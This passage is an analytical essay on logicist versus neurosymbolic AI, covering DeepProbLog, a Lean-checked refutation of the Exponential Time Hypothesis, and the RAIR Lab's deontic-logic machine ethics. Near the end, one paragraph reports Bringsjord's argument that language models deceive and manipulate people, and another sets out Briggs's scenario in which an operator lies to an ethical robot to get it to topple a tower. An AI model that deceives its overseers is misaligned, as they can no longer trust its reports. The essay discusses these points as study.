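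Delgrande and colleagues are as convinced as Bringsjord that declarative knowledge matters, and they call it essential to "any ultimate, general theory of intelligence." Later in their manifesto, however, they accept that it is still an open question whether general intelligence has to be based on knowledge in their sense. They also write that researchers arguably still do not know how to fully represent and reason with statements such as "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly," despite decades of work. No project in the field has produced a successful system for broad common-sense reasoning.

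The manifesto's history of robotics is a useful test of what separation can do. In the late 1960s, the robot Shakey used explicit knowledge to plan how to move objects between rooms. Knowledge representation then played almost no part in robotics for a long time, because roboticists first had to solve more immediate problems such as navigating safely. Probabilistic methods brought the breakthrough in the mid-1990s, and roboticists then began using logic again alongside them. In Rhino, a museum tour-guide robot, the logic-based language Golog controlled the high-level behavior. Logicists can take some comfort that years of working apart did not make their methods useless to roboticists. But Golog could be used in Rhino only because other people had already worked out how to make robots navigate safely.

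Delgrande and colleagues also describe systems in which the two approaches are much harder to pull apart. DeepProbLog, for example, can train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits without ever being given the correct label for a single digit. It receives pairs of images along with their sum. If the sum is 3, a logic program works out that the digits must be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The network supplies a probability for each possible reading of each image, and the program combines them:

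P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0)

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first image shows a 0, and so on. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct sum more probable. A pair with a sum of 3 could be any of several combinations, but a pair with a sum of 0 must be two zeros, and over many pairs the network can learn to tell all ten digits apart. The logic program is part of the training, so whoever designs such a system needs to understand both logic and neural networks.

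### The case for neurosymbolic AI

DeepProbLog is an example of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols or logic. One of its advocates is Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh who helped edit the Dagstuhl manifesto. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle sets out to correct misunderstandings about logic and argues that symbolic formalisms are valuable for modeling uncertain worlds. Bringsjord would agree with much of this, but Belle uses it to argue for combining logic with learning.

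Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that combining logic with neural networks is the most promising path for AI, although they do not think it will be enough by itself. They think logic needs to be supplemented because designers almost never have complete knowledge of a domain, can seldom be sure that a statement is true without exception, and have to deal with data from cameras and microphones. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, so nobody could write a rule for each. Neural networks handle such data well, but they can produce outputs that violate a known constraint, which is dangerous when safety depends on that constraint.

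Part of their case is that language models reason poorly. They cite 2025 studies in which models struggled to carry out precise procedures, and infer that the technology is probably unreliable for complex reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that inference much harder to defend. The argument about guarantees has held up better, because a system that usually reasons well can still make a mistake that nobody notices.

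The label "neurosymbolic" is also very broad. Belle and Marcus apply it to language models that run computer code, though they concede in a footnote that people may dispute whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. If every model with access to a programming language is neurosymbolic, the success of neurosymbolic AI is weak evidence for the value of logic. Logicists who defined "logic" too broadly had the same problem.

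How tightly a system joins its parts matters more to whether the fields can separate. In Logic-LM, which Belle and Marcus also discuss, a language model translates a problem from English into formulas, and a separate solver works out the answer. Separate groups of specialists could build the two parts with little contact, as long as they agreed on a format for the formulas. DeepProbLog would be much harder to divide this way.

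### A learned model and a proof checker

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. The New York Times covered it in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns a problem in logic called 3-SAT. The input is a formula such as

(p ∨ q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬p ∨ r ∨ s)

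in which each bracket joins up to three variables or their negations with "or." The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Cleverer algorithms do better, but the hypothesis was that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas.

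Refuting this requires an algorithm that beats the bound for every such c, and a proof that the algorithm is always correct and fast enough. Testing it on examples would not be enough, because there are infinitely many formulas. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

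In OpenAI's refutation, the learned model came up with the argument and Lean checked it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that reads definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks that every step follows by the rules of its logic. It rejects a proof with a gap, even if the argument looks plausible to a human reader. People still have to make sure that the formal theorem means what they think it means, but they can do this without going through the whole proof.

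This is an awkward success for logicists. Machine learning, the approach Bringsjord expected to reach a dead end, has now made the kind of contribution to the formal sciences that he said had never happened. In McCarthy's plan for AI, a program would use logic to work out what to do. A proof checker has a smaller role, because it only checks a proof it is given and does not choose the problem or devise the algorithm.

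Connectionists cannot claim all the credit either. A neural network's confidence in an argument does not show that the argument is valid. Lean guaranteed validity, which training could not do. Lean also checks proofs the same way whatever their source, so its developers could improve it without knowing anything about neural networks. This counts in favor of Bringsjord's proposal, because it shows that logicists can do valuable work largely on their own.

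The point is weaker when logic both guides the search for a proof and checks the result. Belle and Marcus describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, as a language model that feeds into a search through formal proofs in Lean. To improve such a system, researchers need to know which steps the model is likely to suggest and which ones Lean will accept. A logicist field "entirely divorced" from machine learning would train people in only the second.

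## How does the proposal relate to the lab's machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. Bringsjord's lab was working on it before the 2008 paper appeared. In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello contributed *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* to a symposium on the subject. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) described a general method. Its manuscript is dated May 16, 2006, two months before Bringsjord gave his "Logicist Manifesto" talk at Dartmouth. The manifesto and the lab's machine ethics may have developed together.

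At least two later ethics papers cite the manifesto, but not for its call to leave AI. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, list it among arguments for logicist AI. They then call for "an ecumenical outlook" and write that they would be "thrilled" if someone could integrate machine learning with rigorous ethical principles. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021), the same authors cite the manifesto for its picture of how a logic-based agent gets from percepts to actions. They also describe AI researchers of all kinds as working "under the umbrella" of AI, whereas Bringsjord's 2008 abstract called for logicists to leave the field.

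### Acting only on proof

The 2006 paper asks how people can know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield will behave ethically. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that the robot should perform only actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The method has three steps:

1. People choose an ethical code, C. It can be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture, and can include specific rules, such as which medical procedures are permitted in which circumstances.
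2. Engineers translate the code into a set of formulas, Φ_C. They add general truths about things like time and events (Ω) and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of the hospital (Φ_D).
3. Before each significant action, the robot looks for a proof from Φ_D ∪ Φ_C ∪ Ω that the action is permissible. If it cannot settle the question, it stops and people investigate with the help of theorem provers.

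Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. The example compares four candidate codes. A harsh code obliges the first robot to end life support, and its extended version also obliges the second to delay the drug. A kinder code forbids only the delay, and its extended version forbids both acts. For each code, the system checks whether the best outcome (life support continues and the drug arrives on time) is provable. It is provable only under the extended kinder code, and only on the assumption that the robots fulfill their strictest obligations.

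Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proofs are a better basis for trust than tests, because a robot that has passed every test may still fail the next one. This is true, but a proof guarantees only that an action is permitted under code C if the formulas are true and the prover works correctly. It does not show that the model of the hospital is accurate, that the robot has identified the right patient, or that C is a good code, since the same prover would certify switching off life support under the harsh code.

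The paper leaves the choice of ethical code to people. It concedes that the method is "impotent" where people cannot formulate a code, and recommends keeping robots out of life-or-death situations in those cases.

The paper also describes a problem that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised in 1963. In standard deontic logic, ○P means that P ought to be the case. Suppose that:

- Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation: ○s
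- It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to: ○(s → t)
- If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that: ¬s → ○¬t
- He does not perform it: ¬s

The first two statements imply ○t, and the last two imply ○¬t. The situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic ○t and ○¬t contradict each other. Once one surgeon had neglected his duty, a robot that acts on proofs could use the contradiction to prove that any action was permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues knew of deontic logics that avoid the problem and were trying to adapt and automate them.

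### The doctrine of double effect

The lab's most detailed formalization is of the doctrine of double effect, a principle for deciding when an act with both good and bad effects is allowed. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, which does not cite the manifesto, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) express the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), the lab's logic for events, beliefs, intentions and obligations.

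DCEC represents changing facts as "fluents," and Holds(f, t) means that fluent f holds at time t. It adds the operators K, B and I for knowledge, belief and intention. For example, K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t. The formula O(a, t, σ, χ) means that in situation σ, a ought to bring about χ. Tying each obligation to a situation is meant to block contradictions such as the one in Chisholm's paradox.

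DCEC blocks certain substitutions inside mental operators such as "knows", because they can produce contradictions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe, who is in fact the owner, is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary first-order predicate, a prover could substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the detective both knows and does not know that Moe is the killer.

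The formalization uses a function μ that gives each fluent a utility at each time. Good effects have positive utility and bad effects negative. Γ is the background information, αᴵ the set of fluents that action α starts, αᵀ the set that it ends, and H the time horizon. An action α by agent a at time t complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- **F₁: The action is not forbidden.** Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
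- **F₂: The net utility exceeds a positive threshold γ.** Γ ⊢ Σ(y = t+1 … H) [Σ(f ∈ αᴵ) μ(f, y) − Σ(f ∈ αᵀ) μ(f, y)] > γ
- **F₃ₐ: The agent intends at least one good effect.** Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good g that α starts, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(b, y)) for some bad b that it ends. F₂ must still hold without the other good effects.
- **F₃ᵦ: The agent intends no bad effect.** Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad b that α starts, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y)) for every good g that it ends.
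- **F₄: The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.** Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)), with parallel versions for effects that stop holding.

The paper's formula for F₁ has another ¬ in front of the O, which would reverse its meaning, so the version here follows the paper's wording instead. A fifth condition, F₅, requires that the agent would rather not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give no formula for it because it needs difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

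The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to." To test whether one effect is a means to a later one, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the first. If the second effect then no longer happens, the first was a means to it.

### The trolley test

In both of the paper's test scenarios, a runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P₁ at position 4 and P₂ at position 5. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 to track 2, where it will kill P₃. In the second, the agent can push P₃ onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley but kills P₃. Each death has a utility of −1 and everything else 0, and γ is 0.5.

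Both actions pass F₂. Once the danger is over, each moment contributes −1 for P₃'s death and +2 for the two deaths avoided, a total of 1. Both actions also pass F₁ and F₃, so the verdict depends on F₄. If the program deletes P₃ from the first scenario, the switched trolley still misses P₁ and P₂, so P₃'s death is only a side effect. If it deletes P₃ from the second, nothing stops the trolley and both people die. P₃ was therefore a means of saving them, so the push fails F₄.

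The program used 39 formulas to simulate the switch, which took 1.116 seconds, and 38 to simulate the push, which took 0.801 seconds. Checking F₁ and F₃ took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, and checking F₄ took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. The verdicts agree with what Marc Hauser and colleagues found when they put such dilemmas to many people, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried only two of that study's 19 trolley problems. They also directly gave the agent the obligation to save P₁ and P₂, so it did not have to work out what mattered.

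The test for "means" has trouble when the good and bad effects involve the same person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and admit that it becomes less intuitive when two events share an object. To invent an example, suppose a drug makes a patient drowsy and then relieves her pain. Deleting every formula about the patient also deletes the relief, so the drowsiness appears to count as a means to the relief, and F₄ would forbid the drug. Yet pain relief with side effects is a standard case in which people use the doctrine to justify treatment.

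F₁ and F₃ᵦ are also weaker in one respect than the 2006 method, which required a proof that the robot's action was permissible. They require only that nobody can prove that the action is forbidden or that the agent intends harm. If a designer forgets to include a prohibition, the 2006 method makes the robot stop and ask, but F₁ lets it go ahead. No general procedure can confirm that a first-order proof does not exist, so a program sometimes has to stop searching and assume that there is none.

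### Automating the proofs

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain why ordinary theorem provers are not enough. An ethical principle may refer to what an agent believed and intended at the time of the action, require comparing all the available actions, and depend on what the agent believes about itself. A prover for ethics should also handle arithmetic and causation, explain its reasoning, and find the most ethical action as well as check a given one.

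In their technique, called "shadowing," the program replaces each formula about a mental state or obligation with a new, unstructured symbol, then calls a fast first-order prover. In the knife example, "the detective knows that the owner is the killer" might become A₁ and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" A₂. The prover cannot substitute a name inside A₁, so the false contradiction never arises. If the prover finds no proof, the program applies the special rules for belief and obligation, adds the results to its premises, and tries again.

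The paper gives the algorithm for a small fragment of DCEC that does not cover beliefs about oneself. It leaves proofs of the algorithm's soundness and completeness for future work. Soundness is especially important because an unsound prover could certify a forbidden action. Scale is another open question. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that a real robot would need at most about four million formulas, roughly 100,000 times as many as in the trolley scenarios.

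According to its publication list, the RAIR Lab has since extended the approach to virtue ethics, self-sacrifice and "ethical operating systems." The last of these would build ethical controls into a robot's operating system, where other software could not easily bypass them.

### Building a system or checking one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two ways to use their formalization. Engineers can build a logic-based system that follows the doctrine from the start, or add a layer that checks an existing system. Logicists could do much of the first on their own, at least if someone else provided the perception. The second is harder to reconcile with a separate field, because the existing system may be a neural network.

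The difficulty is that the doctrine depends on intentions. Imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars have the same utilities, options and behavior, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine. Intentions also cannot be inferred from utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach.

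The checking layer therefore needs access to at least the system's intentions and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this the "gray box requirement." A classical planner easily meets the first half because a programmer gives it an explicit goal. They also sketch how to add goal states to a kind of probabilistic model that maximizes rewards. They say the method can apply to neural networks too, but they don't sketch how.

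Someone would have to find out which states inside a network amount to an intention, which takes expertise in neural networks as well as a precise definition of intention. The two sides could not agree on a format for reporting intentions and then work separately, because the reports also have to be true. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can be checked in Lean regardless of how the author arrived at it.

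Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider asking the system what it intends, but point out that this means relying on its honesty. Bringsjord has since argued, in *On the Dark (Linguistic) Arts Practiced by Today's Large Language Models*, that language models engage in many forms of deception and manipulation. He asks whether a mathematical definition of these "dark arts" could help protect people from them. Such a definition might make deception easier to recognize, but somebody would still have to work out what a model believes and intends.

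### Deceiving an ethical robot

Gordon Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would not make a robot behave ethically. He imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. In his example, a red tower belongs to someone else.

The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it obeys, because nobody gave it a rule connecting "go straight" with the tower's collapse. A programmer can add that rule, but it may not cover a red tower hidden behind another one, or a neighboring tower falling on the red one. If the programmer tries to cover everything, the robot may spend all its time working out irrelevant consequences. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty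 of deciding which consequences of an action matter without going through them all.

The operator can also lie. One version of the robot believes whatever it hears, so the operator says its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The next version trusts its sensors, so the operator says the owner has given the tower away. A third stops believing the operator once the operator gives an unethical order. This works against liars, but it makes the robot useless to anyone who forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot needs a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend.

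Under the lab's method, the robot's proof may be valid in each of these cases, but a premise is false or missing. DCEC offers some of what Briggs asks for, since it can represent other agents' beliefs and intentions. One of its rules avoids the first robot's gullibility, because a listener who is told φ concludes only that the speaker *believes* φ. But a liar does not believe what he says, so the rule still leads the robot to a false conclusion about him.

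The mass-shootings paper illustrates how much machine ethics can depend on knowing what people intend. Bringsjord and colleagues propose guns with an AI that locks them when firing would be unethical. In separate simulations, their prover took less than a second to show that a would-be killer's gun must lock and 3 seconds to show that the police officers' guns must not. The researchers accept that such an AI must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends. The simulations start from formulas that already contain this information, so they don't test the hardest part, which is obtaining it.

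### Conflicting reports

The other 2021 paper deals with the possibility that a robot's information is wrong. A NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. An "adjudicator" program collects reports on whether the attack would meet the utility condition of double effect:

- A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside, so the attack would achieve nothing.
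- A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone who is both inside and not inside, and the adjudicator treats it as having no opinion.
- A wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, which counts in favor of the attack.
- After a repair, the low-altitude drone looks through a window and finds two civilians with a car engine.

The adjudicator concludes that the attack is not permissible. Other things being equal, it rates a claim as more reasonable if more agents believe it, and at the end two agents oppose the attack and one favors it. Its reasoning about each agent's report took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds.

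The verdict is right, but one of the two votes comes from the high-altitude drone, which wrongly believes the building is empty. Two radars with the same fault could presumably have outvoted a working drone. Bringsjord and colleagues stress that their adjudicator can weigh the strength of arguments as well as count opinions, but this scenario does little to test that.

They also respond to the objection that their work leaves out perception, saying they hope to combine it with research on perception that is "outside our forte." Another objection is that people must write the robot's knowledge by hand. They answer that this knowledge could come from existing databases, and that automated reasoning might generate new knowledge from percepts. The first reply is reasonable, but it makes the robot's ethics depend on other researchers' work.

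The lab has also tried to incorporate that work. In *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020) start from the first case in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. They propose that several AI agents argue for different actions, using both symbolic and connectionist methods, and that an adjudicator choose between them. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* continues the work on unreliable percepts.

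### Principles from ethics, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue for combining logic with machine learning in ethics. They credit Bringsjord and his collaborators as the first they know of to represent philosophically justified principles explicitly in deontic logic. They argue that a system that learns ethics from human behavior learns what people do, not what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, learned from Twitter users and soon posted racist messages.

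In their approach, ethical theory supplies a test and data determine whether an action passes it. One test is that an agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here C stands for the reasons, A for the action, P for "it is physically possible that," and ◇ₐ for "agent a can rationally believe that." For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren whenever it would shorten the trip, even without an emergency. If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and sirens would then no longer shorten trips. Whether other drivers would do so is a question about human behavior, which machine learning could help answer.

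This is a good argument that data alone cannot justify an ethical principle. It does not show that a machine has to store the principle as a formula, because people could justify a principle themselves and then train a neural network to follow it. Kim and colleagues think the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must use explicit rules, and being able to check those rules is an advantage. But even on their view, a logicist working alone can state only the conditions under which the siren would be permissible, and needs someone else to find out whether they hold.
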